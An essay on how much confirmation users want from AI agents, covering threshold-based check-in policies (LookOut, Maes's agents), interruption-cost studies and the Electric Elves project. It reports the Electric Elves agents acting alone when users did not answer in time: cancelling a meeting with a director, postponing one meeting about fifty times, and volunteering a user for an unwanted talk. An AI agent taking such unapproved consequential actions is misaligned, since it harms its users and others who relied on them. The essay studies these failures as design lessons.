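# How much confirmation different people want from AI agents

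## What it means to want an agent to check with you

An AI agent is a software system that contains one or more AI models and takes actions, such as sending an email, editing a file or booking a room, as well as producing text. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines agents similarly, and defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers intend it to work without the user's involvement. Every agent therefore needs some rule about which of its actions need the user's approval. People who use agents want different rules, and it is harder than it looks to say exactly what they disagree about.

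In an invented example, Ruth, a solicitor, and Owen, who runs a software team, each ask an agent to rearrange their week because they will be away on Thursday and Friday. Each has eight meetings to move. Ruth wants to see every new time before the agent tells anyone else, because her clients remember a clumsy cancellation. Owen doesn't want to hear from the agent until it has finished, because his colleagues move meetings every day. An agent that suits one of them will annoy the other, even if it picks the same eight slots for both.

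Suppose an agent has to move eight meetings in a week, and for each one it drafts a note, changes the calendar entry and sends the note, making 24 steps in all. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a test of what personal agents remember about their users, describes three levels of autonomy. A "reactive" agent asks before each draft, record change and outward message, so it makes 24 requests. A "self-directed" agent drafts and makes routine changes alone but asks before anything goes out, so it makes eight. An "autonomous" agent does everything without asking and reports afterwards. *PrefIx* (2026), an earlier test environment by the same four researchers, also includes a batch setting, in which the user approves a related group of actions once, so a single request could cover all eight moves.

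An agent's check-in policy is the rule that decides when it asks, when it acts and reports, and when it does nothing. Such policies predate today's agents. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz described a calendar assistant that chose among doing nothing, asking and acting, based on how confident it was about what the user wanted. Mixed-initiative interaction means that either the person or the system may take the next step. Marti Hearst introduced the essays by Allen, Horvitz and colleagues in *Mixed-Initiative Interaction* the same year, and called it a flexible strategy in which human and computer each contribute what they do best, at the most appropriate time.

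### How an agent involves a person

Ruth's agent does not know whether her partners' lunch can move to the following week, so it asks her. This is a clarifying question, in which the agent asks for missing information about what the user wants. Later it has found a slot and written the note to a client, and it stops to ask whether to send it. This is a confirmation request, a pause in which an agent asks the user to approve an action or a plan before going on. The two look alike on a screen, but Ruth has to think about her lunch to answer the question, while she can say yes to the request without reading it. After many requests, saying yes without reading becomes a habit known as approval fatigue.

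An agent can bring the same decision to the user as a question or as a request for approval. In an example from Feng, McDonald and Zhang, an agent is writing a research report. If the user is a consultant, the agent may ask what the report should be like. If the user is an approver, the agent picks a format itself and asks for a sign-off, offering alternatives only if the user refuses. Li and colleagues' *PrefIx* treats confirmation as one preference and the handling of missing or ambiguous information as others, each with its own settings (everything at once, or bit by bit). Owen could want no approval requests and still want every question up front on Monday morning.

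Deferral means leaving a decision to the user. For example, the agent lists three possible slots for a difficult client and Ruth picks one. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026), a proposed catalogue of user settings, treats deferral as the safe fallback. Users sort tasks into tiers, for example by how sensitive the data are, how large the consequences are and how easy they are to undo, and choose the tiers in which the agent may act alone. If a task needs instructions and the user is not there to give them, the agent leaves the decision to the user or declines the task.

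An agent asking for confirmation waits for the user's answer before it acts. A report after the fact, which tells the user what the agent has already done, is easy to mistake for such a request, partly because of the vocabulary. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) uses the phrase "confirm-at-the-end" for the dominant arrangement of its time, in which the agent works from start to finish and the user inspects only the result. If the result is a draft that has never left the user's own computer, inspecting it serves as approval, since the user can still throw the draft away. For Ruth, inspection comes too late because eight clients already have the email. *PrefIx* also classifies messages by whether the agent waits. It separates "narrative" messages, which explain without stopping the work, from "dialogue control" messages, which hold it until the user replies. "I am moving the review to Friday",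 sent while the agent is moving the review, is a narrative message, even if it sounds polite.

Unrequested contact is when an agent starts the exchange itself, for example by writing to Ruth because a rail strike threatens Wednesday's client visit. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) calls the underlying behaviour proactivity and defines it as anticipating a user's needs without an explicit request. The paper also distinguishes how far such an agent goes, from preparing material and keeping it back, to suggesting something for review, to acting without further confirmation. If the agent suggests a new train to Ruth and waits for her yes, its unrequested message is also a confirmation request.

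Each of these preferences is separate, so a person can combine them in ways that look odd. Li and colleagues' *Why Bother Me Again?* has three settings for autonomy, three for how the agent gathers missing information and two for unprompted outreach, which already makes 18 combinations. The paper calls such wishes interaction preferences. They concern how a user wants help, such as how often the agent asks and how much it tells, rather than what the user wants done. "No meetings before ten" is a wish about the calendar, while "ask me before you move anything" is an interaction preference. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) similarly separates how much of a task the AI carries out from how much it collaborates, how much it leads and who has final authority, so a user can delegate all the work and still make the final decision.

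The interruption cost of a question is the time, effort and annoyance it imposes on a particular person at a particular moment. Horvitz wrote of the cost of "bothering a user needlessly", and noted that unwanted help does more harm when the user is concentrating harder on something else. Ruth may therefore welcome a request at nine that she would resent at eleven, when she is halfway through a contract.

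Two arrangements apply regardless of what the user would like at that moment. Under auto-approve, an agent acts without the user approving each action, though something else may still check those actions. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* notes that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, now starts interactive sessions in a mode where a classifier, an automatic filter, approves actions in the user's place. A mandatory confirmation is a request for approval that the agent makes whatever the user's preference, usually before an irreversible or harmful action. Feng, McDonald and Zhang point out that an agent told to seek approval for consequential actions may still be unable to tell reliably which ones those are.

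### What people say, what they choose, and what would serve them

"Owen wants few confirmations" can mean three things. Stated confirmation is the amount of asking Owen says he wants, for example in a survey. Revealed confirmation is the amount he chooses in use, through the settings he keeps and the requests he reads or approves without reading. Beneficial confirmation is the amount that would serve him best, counting both the mistakes it would catch and the interruptions it would cause. All three can differ. Owen may say he hates being asked and then stop the agent halfway to look at what it is doing. Ruth may insist on 24 requests and approve each within a second, in which case she has chosen to receive requests but not to check them.

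The economics paper *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) distinguishes revealed preferences, the tastes that would explain what a person does, from normative preferences, which represent the person's actual interests. Sometimes there is no reason to separate them, as when a child picks chocolate over vanilla. But a worker who puts all her retirement savings into her employer's shares may have misjudged the risk. Some choices about agents are matters of taste, such as whether to get a message each time a team meeting moves. Letting an agent delete folders without asking looks more like the worker's choice, because the person may have misjudged the risk.

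Beshears and colleagues name five circumstances that make people's choices poor evidence of their interests: passive choice, complexity, limited experience, marketing, and trade-offs over time. All five apply to choices about AI agents. Many users never open the settings page, so when a company changes the default, its usage records change even though users' wishes have not. A user may be asked to approve a command she doesn't understand. Users learn slowly from experience, because someone whose agent has never done damage hasn't seen how bad unchecked damage can be. Companies also have an incentive to market autonomy.

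An investment example from Beshears and colleagues can be adapted to the careful reading of a request. Suppose reading takes 4 units of effort at the time and saves 6 units of trouble later, and the person gives anything that is not immediate half its weight. On Sunday, planning for Wednesday, she halves both because both are in the future: −2 + 3 = 1, so she plans to read. On Wednesday the effort is immediate and counts in full, while the saving still counts half: −4 + 3 = −1, so she skips the reading. In general, if β is the weight on later things, she plans on Sunday to read whenever the benefit B exceeds the effort C, but on Wednesday she reads only when βB exceeds C. Ruth switches confirmation on and then clicks through it, and both are her choices. We can't tell from her behaviour alone which of them represents her interests.

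This does not justify a designer ignoring what people choose and imposing what is good for them, because nobody observes beneficial confirmation directly. Beshears and colleagues list six ways to identify normative preferences, including what people report and what they prefer once informed, and consider none ideal. What Owen says and what he does are both evidence of what would benefit him, though each has its own faults. A study that measures one of these three things has not measured the other two.

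### Between people, across situations, over time

Even within one of the three, what people want varies from person to person, across situations and over time. Li and colleagues give the example of a user who lets an agent act freely at work but requires confirmation before it messages family. Another user in the same paper, whose agent sent a message too early, requires confirmation for similar actions from then on. Oh and colleagues describe a developer whose wishes vary with both situation and time. The developer lets an agent edit test code without review but reviews its changes to the application itself, then starts reviewing the test code as well after repeated errors.

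*Why Bother Me Again?* writes a preference as p with four labels for the user u, the context c, the attribute a (such as confirmation) and the time t. Changing only u shows how preferences differ between people, changing only c shows how they differ across situations, and changing only t shows how they differ over time. Averaging over the labels loses these differences.

An invented table shows the loss. In it, Ruth, Owen and their friend Hanna each say how many of an agent's actions, out of ten, should wait for approval.

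| | Moving meetings | Messaging family | Booking travel | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Owen | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hanna | 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Average | 3.3 | 6.7 | 5 | 5 |

The overall average is 5, but an agent that asked about five actions in ten would match only one of the nine cells, Hanna's travel. It would ask Ruth too little and Owen too much. Hanna's own average is also 5, yet she would get five requests too many about meetings and five too few about her family. The overall average would still be 5 if all three people wanted five requests for every kind of task, and then one setting would suit everyone. It would also be 5 if all three had Hanna's preferences, and then each kind of task would need its own setting, the same for everyone. As it is, the agent needs to ask Ruth and Owen only one question, on the first day, but it needs a separate answer from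 Hanna for each kind of task.

Averages can also hide changes over time. Suppose that in April Owen's agent moves a meeting with a visitor who has already boarded a plane, and Owen raises his figure for meetings from 1 to 9. In the same month Ruth lowers hers from 9 to 1 after a long run of good moves by her agent. The average for meetings is still 3.3 and the overall average is still 5. Measures of variation can mislead too. The squared distances of the nine cells from 5 add up to 146 in both months, but differences between the three people's averages account for about 66 per cent of that total in March and about 7 per cent in April. A researcher who saw only the April figures might conclude that people hardly differ, when they now differ mostly on particular tasks rather than in their averages.

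A single observation doesn't show what someone wants in general. If Owen turns off confirmations while an agent is scheduling his meetings, he may dislike being asked about anything, dislike being asked about meetings, or have come to trust this agent. These explanations lead to different predictions about whether he will want to be asked the next day, when the agent is sending a message to his mother.

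The average preference is a fair compromise only if asking too often and asking too rarely are equally bad, but the first may waste a minute while the second may lose a client. How an agent should handle this variation depends on two questions. Can one check-in policy be right for everyone, perhaps one that requires confirmation in the worst cases and never asks otherwise? If not, what would an agent have to learn about each person, and keep up to date, to fit its check-ins to them?

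## LookOut and other early assistants that set a threshold for each user

In the 1990s, designers of calendar and email assistants found a simple way to let each user adjust when the agent asked for confirmation. The agent compared its confidence with a threshold that the user could move. Horvitz explained the reasoning most fully in his account of LookOut, a 1999 calendar assistant that ran on top of Microsoft Outlook and offered to schedule meetings proposed by email.

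### How LookOut chose between acting, asking and staying silent

Each time the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user would want to check the calendar or make an appointment because of it. The estimate came from a text classifier, a program that learns from examples which words go with which category. Horvitz first trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar and half not. It then kept learning from its own user by storing a message as another relevant example if the user opened the calendar soon after reading it.

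LookOut estimated the probability that a user wanted help with scheduling. It did nothing when the probability was low, asked when it was in a middle range and acted when it was high. To act, it took the date and time from the message, opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. If the message gave no exact time, LookOut opened the most likely day, week or month instead of guessing a slot.

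When LookOut acted, the appointment stayed on the screen until the user corrected and saved it, so a wrong guess took only a few clicks to fix. In one mode, an animated character asked its question aloud and waited for a time that depended on the probability. If the user didn't answer, the character made an apologetic gesture and vanished without taking any action.

LookOut's users could switch off automatic help and click an icon when they wanted it. In that mode, the icon could still show a red tick whenever LookOut would have acted. Users could set the two thresholds directly, or rate how good or bad each outcome was and let LookOut calculate the thresholds. Horvitz had timed several users and found that they wanted to spend more time on longer messages before accepting help, though the delay levelled off at some length. Users could keep the standard delay before an offer, set a different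 one, or have LookOut fit a delay to their own reading habits.

Horvitz published no figures on which settings people chose or whether they changed the defaults. His earlier Lumiere project, from which Microsoft derived its Office Assistant, had an even simpler control. *Making Agents Less Annoying* describes it as a "volume control" that let users set how likely it had to be that they needed help before the system offered any. The paper calls this ironic, since the Office Assistant was later heavily criticized.

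### Where the thresholds come from

Horvitz's method assigns a value to each of six outcomes, since the system can act, ask or do nothing, and the user either wants the service or doesn't. The system uses the probability that the user wants the service to calculate the expected value of each option, then takes the option with the highest. Plotted against that probability, each option's expected value is a straight line, and the thresholds are the points where the lines cross.

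Four quantities are enough to work the thresholds out by hand. Suppose an agent is considering moving a meeting and telling the other person. Let p be the probability that the user wants this, B the benefit if the agent does it and the user wanted it, L the loss if the agent does it and the user didn't, and c the cost to the user of being asked. Doing nothing counts as zero. The expected values are then:

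- doing nothing: 0
- acting: pB − (1 − p)L
- asking: pB − c

The last line holds because a user who wants the action says yes and gains B, while a user who doesn't want it says no and loses nothing, and c is subtracted in both cases.

Asking is better than acting when pB − c > pB − (1 − p)L. The pB terms cancel, leaving (1 − p)L > c, which means the expected loss that asking prevents must be greater than c. Solving for p gives **p < 1 − c/L**. Asking is better than doing nothing when pB − c > 0, so **p > c/B**.

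Two users might have the same stakes, L = 20 and B = 10, but a question lowers the expected value by 1 unit for user A and 4 units for user B. The agent should ask user A whenever p is between 0.10 and 0.95, and user B only when p is between 0.40 and 0.80. The table gives the expected values at three points.

| Probability that the user wants the action | Acting (either user) | Asking user A | Asking user B | Best for A | Best for B |
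|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −14 | 1 | −2 | ask | do nothing |
| 0.6 | −2 | 5 | 2 | ask | ask |
| 0.9 | 7 | 8 | 5 | ask | act |

At 0.9, A wants the agent to ask and B wants it to act, even though the agent knows the same about both of them. If they have to share a rule, A loses 1 unit under a rule to act, and B loses 2 units under a rule to ask.

B wants the agent to do more without asking, and also to make fewer offers. At 0.9, B wants it to go ahead, and at 0.2, B wants it to do nothing, though A would welcome a question. A single control that runs from cautious to bold can't express both preferences, and neither could Lumiere's volume control, so the agent needs two thresholds for each user.

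The band for asking also shrinks as questions become more burdensome to the user. With these stakes it closes when c reaches about 6.7 (in general, BL/(B + L)). The agent should never question someone who finds questions that burdensome, and should instead act when p is above 2/3 and do nothing when it is below. The numbers here are invented, and the burden of an interruption on different people has to be measured.

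The thresholds also depend on the stakes. If L rises from 20 to 100 because the other person is an important client, the upper threshold rises from 0.95 to 0.99 for A and from 0.80 to 0.96 for B, while the lower thresholds don't change. In Horvitz's milder examples, the threshold for acting falls when the user has a large screen, because an unwanted calendar window is less of a nuisance, and when the user is in a hurry, because they lose more if LookOut fails to help.

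All of this assumes that the user always answers, and answers correctly. If the user instead says yes to everything they want but catches only a share r of the actions they don't want, asking is worth pB − (1 − p)(1 − r)L − c. It beats acting only when p < 1 − c/(rL), and it beats doing nothing only when p > (c + (1 − r)L) / (B + (1 − r)L). If both users catch half the mistakes, A's band narrows to between 0.55 and 0.90. B's disappears, because p would have to be both above 0.70 and below 0.60. Approval fatigue therefore changes which requests an agent should make, and for some users the agent should not ask at all.

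### Maes's "tell-me" and "do-it" thresholds

*Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993), published six years before LookOut, described an email assistant and a calendar assistant from the MIT Media Lab with the same three-way choice. The user set the thresholds, with no cost calculation behind them. Above the "tell-me" threshold, the agent suggested an action, which the user could accept or ignore. Above the higher "do-it" threshold, it acted without asking first and kept a record the user could ask to see. Each kind of action had its own pair of thresholds, so a user could demand more confidence before the agent did something hard to reverse, which amounts to allowing for a larger L in the terms above.

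The confidence came from memory. The agent stored every situation it had seen with what the user did in it, such as an invitation and the user's reply. For a new invitation it found the most similar stored cases, five in the version that they tested, and predicted the reply that scored highest among them, with closer cases counting for more. Its confidence was:

(1 − (d₁/n₁) / (d₂/n₂)) × n/5

Here d₁ is the distance to the nearest case with the predicted reply and n₁ is the number of such cases, d₂ and n₂ are the same for other replies, and n is how many of the five cases were close enough to count. For example, if all five count, and the user accepted in four, the nearest at distance 2, and declined in one at distance 6, the confidence is 1 − 0.5/6, or about 0.92. If the user instead accepted in three, the nearest at distance 3, and declined in two, the nearest at distance 4, the confidence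 is 1 − 1/2, or 0.50. With a tell-me threshold of 0.4 and a do-it threshold of 0.8, the agent accepts the first invitation by itself and only suggests accepting the second.

Horvitz remarked that anyone who sets thresholds directly is implicitly assuming some set of costs and benefits. The formulas above let us infer part of that assumption from the thresholds. If the tell-me threshold t₁ equals c/B and the do-it threshold t₂ equals 1 − c/L, then L/B = t₁/(1 − t₂). User A, who picks 0.10 and 0.95, and user B, who picks 0.4 and 0.8, both behave as though a wrong action were twice as bad as a right one is good. They differ only in how much they mind being asked a question. This inference is rough for Maes's agents, because their confidence measures resemblance to past cases and may not match how often the prediction is right. An agent with a confidence of 0.8 might be right 95% of the time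 or only 60% of the time.

Maes and Kozierok wanted to show users a chart of the agent's past predictions, right and wrong, with its confidence in each, so that users could see for themselves how its confidence related to its accuracy. In *A Learning Interface Agent for Scheduling Meetings*, Kozierok and Maes (1992) expected users to delegate more as they came to trust the agent. At first the user would do nearly all the scheduling. Later the user might let the agent act without confirmation, but only when the meeting was some time away and the agent's confidence was high.

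The meeting agent was tested on invented invitations to seven simulated users, modelled mostly on members of a university research group. Each user had a separate agent. All seven agents improved, but at different speeds. The two with the most unusual users had the hardest task. Another user also had unusual tastes but disliked setting up weekly meetings, so similar requests kept coming in one by one, which gave the agent plenty of practice. An agent's readiness to act alone thus depends on how predictable its user is, apart from what the user wants.

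Simulated people don't get annoyed or choose thresholds, and tests with real users in the Media Lab's own office had only begun when the 1993 paper came out. Even so, Schiaffino (2006) describes a pair of thresholds set by the user as the most common way to decide when an agent should act, suggest or do nothing.

Maes and Kozierok also said that such learning is worthwhile only if each user's behaviour is repetitive and differs a lot from that of other users. Without repetition there is nothing to learn, and if everyone behaves alike, they thought an agent with built-in knowledge might do better.

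### What went wrong in the Electric Elves

In the Electric Elves project, a research group at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute used learning assistants in its own daily work. Each member had an agent called Friday, which tracked its user's location, rescheduled meetings when the user was running late, ordered lunch and volunteered the user for presentations. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes how the first design failed.

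In that design, whenever a decision came up, Friday asked the user what to do, and then whether the user wanted it to take such decisions alone in future. From the first set of answers it built a decision tree, a branching series of tests on about a dozen features of the situation, that predicted the right action. From the second set it built another tree that predicted whether the user wanted to be asked. If the second tree predicted that the user did not, Friday carried out the action the first tree recommended.

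Early tests went well. Then Friday began to ask users who weren't there to answer, and it waited indefinitely while the other participants sat in the meeting room. The designers added a time limit, so that if the user didn't reply within five minutes, Friday acted. With the agents running around the clock, four failures stood out:

- Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too far from its training examples.
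- Pynadath's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit ran out and forced a choice.
- One Friday delayed the same meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation he didn't want to give, after overgeneralising and then running out of time.

When a user didn't answer within the time limit, LookOut did nothing, but Friday took the action it had asked about. Late replies to Friday therefore had the same effect as careless ones. If half the replies come too late and the agent acts anyway, asking prevents half the mistakes but still interrupts the user every time.

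The second tree had a different weakness. It learned only whether to act autonomously, not how bad a mistake would be, so it could treat cancelling on the director the same as postponing a chat. The 50 delays correctly followed a learned rule, and they inconvenienced everyone else at the meeting. In the formulas above, c, L and B are all the user's. For a calendar agent, a good part of L falls on other people, and learning what the user wants will not reveal that part. Scerri and colleagues thought the trees might eventually have learned all this, but only from a very large amount of data.

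### How the designers responded

Their new design replaced the single choice between asking and acting with a planned sequence. Friday might ask the user, wait, postpone the meeting by 15 minutes to buy time, ask again, and only then decide. The value of a plan depends on when an answer is likely to come:

EU = ∫ P(t) × (Q(t) − W(t)) dt

P(t) is the probability of an answer at time t, Q(t) is how good the decision would be, and W(t) is the harm done by keeping everyone waiting until then. Scerri and colleagues had W(t) rise exponentially, so waiting indefinitely scores very badly. For a small meeting with the user in the office, deciding at once scores 14.8, asking and then deciding scores 41.9, and asking and waiting forever scores −277. For a large meeting in which the user plays a minor part and is out of the department, asking first scores 14.6, the same as deciding at once. Whether it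 was worth asking the same person therefore depended on circumstances such as where they were.

To choose a plan, Friday used a Markov decision process, a standard method for finding the best action in each possible state when outcomes are uncertain. Each meeting had 2,800 states. Wrongly cancelling a meeting carried a heavy penalty, so Friday asked first. It could not reschedule a meeting a fourth time, and one long delay carried a smaller penalty than several short ones. Sending a message to the user's phone carried a larger penalty than showing a box on the user's screen. Like LookOut, Friday assumed that if users answered, they answered correctly.

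Users could also overrule the calculation by forbidding certain actions. Scerri and colleagues reasoned that people know things about themselves that the designer doesn't, but can't express them as probabilities and rewards, and that an agent might make any number of mistakes before learning them. Some users forbade Friday from moving meetings into lunchtime, and some forbade it from acting alone in certain situations, such as at the start of a meeting when the user was in the office. Friday had to find its best plan among those with no chance of breaking these rules. This is a stronger protection than a penalty, because a large enough benefit can outweigh any penalty.

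Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000, and their Fridays monitored nearly 700 meetings. Some users had fewer than 20 meetings and others more than 250. For most users, about half the meetings moved, and Friday usually made at least half of those changes by itself. None of the four failures recurred. Most of the remaining mistakes were questions that Friday asked a few minutes too early.

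That is a good record for an office system in 2000, but the designers were among its users and there was no comparison group. They also didn't count how often each person wanted to be asked, so it is unclear whether Friday suited all ten people equally well. Some users adapted to the agent by turning up a minute or two early in case Friday decided they were late and postponed the meeting. Others were uneasy that it posted their location on a web page. Tambe, Bowring and colleagues (2008) look back on the project in *Electric Elves* and draw lessons about privacy and office etiquette as well as autonomy.

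The redesigned Friday also relied less on learning. The first version had tried to learn from each user's answers when that user wanted to be asked. For the second, the designers set the penalties used in its decisions, and users stated their strongest preferences as prohibitions.

### Putting the individual developer into the formula

Bui and Evangelopoulos (2026), in *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy*, bring learning back in. They work at Google Labs, and their subject is coding agents that watch a project and raise things unasked. They give such an agent four options, which are to notify the developer, ask a question, draft something such as a patch for review, or stay silent. It should choose the option with the highest value of

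E[U(o; θ)] − Cost(s, a; θ)

where o is the outcome of the option, U is how useful that outcome is to the developer, s is the developer's current situation and a is the option itself. The symbol θ stands for what the agent has learned about this particular developer, and it appears in both terms. Horvitz let users adjust both values and thresholds, so this is less of a departure than it looks. The difference is that the agent is to learn θ from the developer's reactions and keep it up to date.

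An agent needs separate estimates of how much each user values a useful message and how much an interruption bothers them. Suppose a useful message is worth 10 to user A and an interruption has a penalty of 1, while for C, a developer, the figures are 40 and 4. The agent should message either of them once the probability that the message is useful reaches 0.10. If a deadline then adds 3 to the penalty for both, A's threshold rises to 4/10, or 0.40, but C's rises only to 7/40, or about 0.18. An agent that had learned only one threshold for each user would still use 0.10 for both.

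Bui and Evangelopoulos present no measured results, but they compared the public documentation of five deployed coding agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code Routines and Google's Jules. They found no description of an agent meaningfully calculating how disruptive an interruption would be, or treating silence as a choice. One of the five, Cursor Automations, had a memory that might carry feedback forward, though it was unclear what the memory changed. This is weak evidence about the agents themselves, which may do more than their documentation describes.

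They suggest estimating the cost term from signals such as idle time, typing rhythm, the calendar and recent dismissals. Dismissals are ambiguous. If C dismisses a warning about a failing test, the warning may have been useless to C or badly timed. In the first case the agent should stop sending such warnings, and in the second it should send the same warning an hour later.

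## Who pays most for an interruption

LookOut and later assistants needed an estimate of how much a question burdens the user, which their designers either guessed or let users specify. Researchers have measured that burden as lost time, stress, annoyance and the dollars a person would pay to avoid an interruption. These measures can give different results for the same interruption, and most studies report only an average across people.

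### Faster work and more stress

In *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008), 48 people, most of them German university students, played a human resources manager clearing an inbox after a holiday. Each person answered three batches of 12 emails, in an order that varied from person to person. Nobody interrupted them during one batch. During another, a "supervisor" phoned or sent a message every two minutes with a question on the same subject as the emails, such as how many employees were in the department that day. During the remaining batch, the questions were about something else, such as how many hot dogs 240 employees would need.

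People got through the emails faster when the supervisor interrupted them. Leaving out the time spent on the supervisor's questions, a batch took 22.8 minutes without interruptions, 20.3 with same-subject questions and 20.6 with unrelated ones. Interrupted people made no more mistakes and were no less polite, though their emails were a little shorter. But their stress ratings, on a scale from 1 to 20, rose from 6.9 to 9.5 with same-subject questions and to 9.1 with unrelated ones. Frustration rose from 4.7 to about 6.5. Mark and colleagues think that people work faster to make up for the time they expect to lose, and that this causes the extra strain.

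The same-subject questions in this experiment most closely resemble an agent asking about the current task. People in an earlier field study had told Mark that such interruptions were useful, but in the experiment they were about as stressful as unrelated questions about hot dogs, so an agent's question can be stressful even when it is relevant.

People also varied widely around these averages. The paper doesn't list individual changes, but its test statistic for stress (F = 20.3, for an average rise of 2.5 points among 48 people) implies that the changes had a standard deviation of about 2.5 × √(48/20.3), or just under 4 points. If the changes followed a bell curve, about a quarter of the participants felt no more stressed than when left alone, while stress rose by more than 6 points for about one in six. Some of that spread is noise, because each person rated each batch only once.

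The break in attention may be the smallest part of the burden. PsyPost's *New psychology research reveals the cognitive cost of smartphone notifications* describes an experiment in which a notification disrupted thinking for about seven seconds. At that rate, the 24 requests in the meeting example would take less than three minutes out of Ruth's week. Most of what she dislikes is probably reading the requests, deciding, and finding her place in the contract again. The disruption in the experiment was greater for people who received many notifications a day and checked their phones often, while total screen time predicted little. These habits may make people easier to distract, or easily distracted people may develop these habits.

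Experiments with AI agents have found similar results for confirmation requests. A review by Li and colleagues cites He and colleagues (2025), who found that having to approve each of an agent's actions made the work feel like more effort but did not change people's trust. It also cites Kirmayr and colleagues (2026), who found that people were less frustrated with an in-car assistant when it gave an update at each step than when it worked in silence. The tasks differed, so the comparison is loose, but people had to respond only to the approval requests.

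The most direct evidence that the same agent bothers some people more than others comes from a workplace study. In *What Can You Do?*, Liao, Davis and colleagues (2016) gave employees an agent for 17 days, and it sometimes started conversations itself. Users who felt more interrupted by this rated the agent lower, and a person's general aversion to messages at work predicted how interrupted they felt. Both measures are reports of disliking interruptions, so the finding does little to explain why people differ. A designer could still use it by asking new users one question about work messages on their first day.

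### Learning when one person is busy

Horvitz and his colleagues at Microsoft separated how likely a person is to be busy from how much that person minds an interruption when busy. Horvitz and Apacible (2003), in *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption*, had people state how much they minded as a price, the number of dollars they would pay to avoid, for example, a phone call or a silent pop-up. The expected cost of an interruption is then

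expected cost = Σ P(state | evidence) × price(state)

where the states are low, medium and high cost, and the evidence includes typing, open windows, calendar entries and voices in the room.

Suppose Ruth would pay $5 to avoid a pop-up when she is busy and $1 when she is free, while Owen would pay 50 cents when busy and nothing when free. If each is 60% likely to be busy, the expected cost of a pop-up is $3.40 for Ruth and $0.30 for Owen. Even if Owen is certain to be busy, a pop-up costs him 50 cents, which is less than the $1 it costs Ruth when she is free.

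To learn the probabilities, Horvitz and Apacible filmed office workers over the shoulder for five hours each. The workers then watched the film and marked when an interruption would have had a low, medium or high cost. Software cut the recordings into two-second slices and learned to predict the mark from the evidence. The table shows how often its predictions were right for two of the workers.

| | Always guessing the commonest mark | Model trained on this person | Model trained on the other person | Model trained on three people together |
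|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | 53% | 73% | 32% | 55% |
| Worker 2 | 37% | 64% | 28% | 66% |

Using the other worker's model was worse than using no model. The pooled model was barely better than guessing for worker 1, but it did as well as the personal model for worker 2.

The test favoured the personal models because Horvitz and Apacible divided the slices at random between training and testing. Worker 1 changed state only about 200 times in 9,384 slices, so a typical stretch lasted about a minute and a half, and nearly every test slice had neighbours from the same stretch in the training data. The borrowed models didn't have this advantage. They may also have failed because one worker was busy more often than the other, in which case the two might still show being busy in the same way. A comparison of only two workers can't establish how often a pooled model would be good enough.

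*BusyBody* (Horvitz, Koch and Apacible, 2004) moved the method from film to everyday work. From time to time, a pop-up asked four Microsoft employees to click "Busy" or "Not Busy". After several weeks, their personal models correctly predicted 87%, 70%, 85% and 71% of the answers held back for testing. The best predictor for a program manager was the number of windows visited in the last five minutes. For the two developers and the leader of a development team, it was the application in use. The paper doesn't report how accurate always guessing the same answer would have been, so 87% could be impressive or could mean that the program manager was nearly always busy. It also didn't test one person's model on another, so the two workers of 2003 are the only comparison between personal and general models. BusyBody counted an ignored pop-up as "busy" if the user was typing or talking, though people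 ignore pop-ups for other reasons.

Asking people whether they are busy interrupts them too, and the four employees found it somewhat annoying. Kapoor and Horvitz (2008), in *Experience Sampling for Building Predictive User Models*, therefore compared four ways of deciding when to ask, using 37 Microsoft employees over two weeks. The simplest version asked at random times, about 21 times a day. The most selective version weighed how much an answer would improve its predictions against the disturbance, and set aside old answers that no longer fitted the situation. It asked about five times a day and predicted 70% of test answers correctly, compared with 66% for the random version. Users rated it 4.9 out of 10 for annoyance, compared with 7.4 for the random version. Every version also sent two random test questions an hour, which users could not tell from the others, so the ratings cover those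 too.

The selective version learned when each person was busy, but it assumed that everyone minded interruptions equally. Kapoor and Horvitz set the cost of a question at $2 for a busy person and $1 for anyone else. Participants disagreed about whether the training would be worth the trouble. Of the 36 who answered a survey afterwards, 22 thought it would. Among nine people who had used the same version, three said yes, five said no and one didn't answer.

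### Which personality traits matter

If a questionnaire could predict how much a person minds interruptions, an agent could skip most of this training. Mark and colleagues measured two traits, openness to new experiences and the need for personal structure, a liking for order and fixed plans. People high in either trait worked faster when interrupted, though the researchers had expected open people to cope best and people who need structure to cope worst. Together the traits accounted for 14% of the variation in time.

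That result doesn't show who is harmed most by interruptions, because it covers only how long people took when interrupted, not how long the same people took when left alone. Suppose one person needs 20 minutes either way, and another needs 28 minutes undisturbed and 24 when interrupted. By this measure the first person copes better, although interruptions didn't change their time and sped the other person up. The paper also doesn't relate the traits to stress, which is where the harm appeared.

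In *My Phone and Me*, Mehrotra, Pejovic and colleagues (2016) related personality traits to how disruptive people said their notifications were. Their Android app recorded notifications and asked users up to four times a day about one they had just handled, including how disruptive it was on a five-point scale. Of the 74 people who installed the app, 20 answered often enough to be included, which gave 10,372 notifications and 474 completed questionnaires. Eleven of the 20 also took a test of the "Big Five" traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness).

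Extraverts reported more disruption. Each 10 extra points on the extraversion scale went with an average rating about 0.17 higher. The five traits together accounted for 74% of the variation between people, but with only 11 people, five sets of random numbers would account for about half of it on average. The paper reports a p-value of 0.014 for the overall result, which looks like a misplaced decimal point. The test statistic printed beside it corresponds to about 0.14, well above the usual 0.05 threshold. The results for speed are stronger. Extraverts took longer to see notifications and to decide what to do with them, and people high in neuroticism were quicker at both. But a quick response may come from someone who minds interruptions very much or from someone who doesn't mind them at all.

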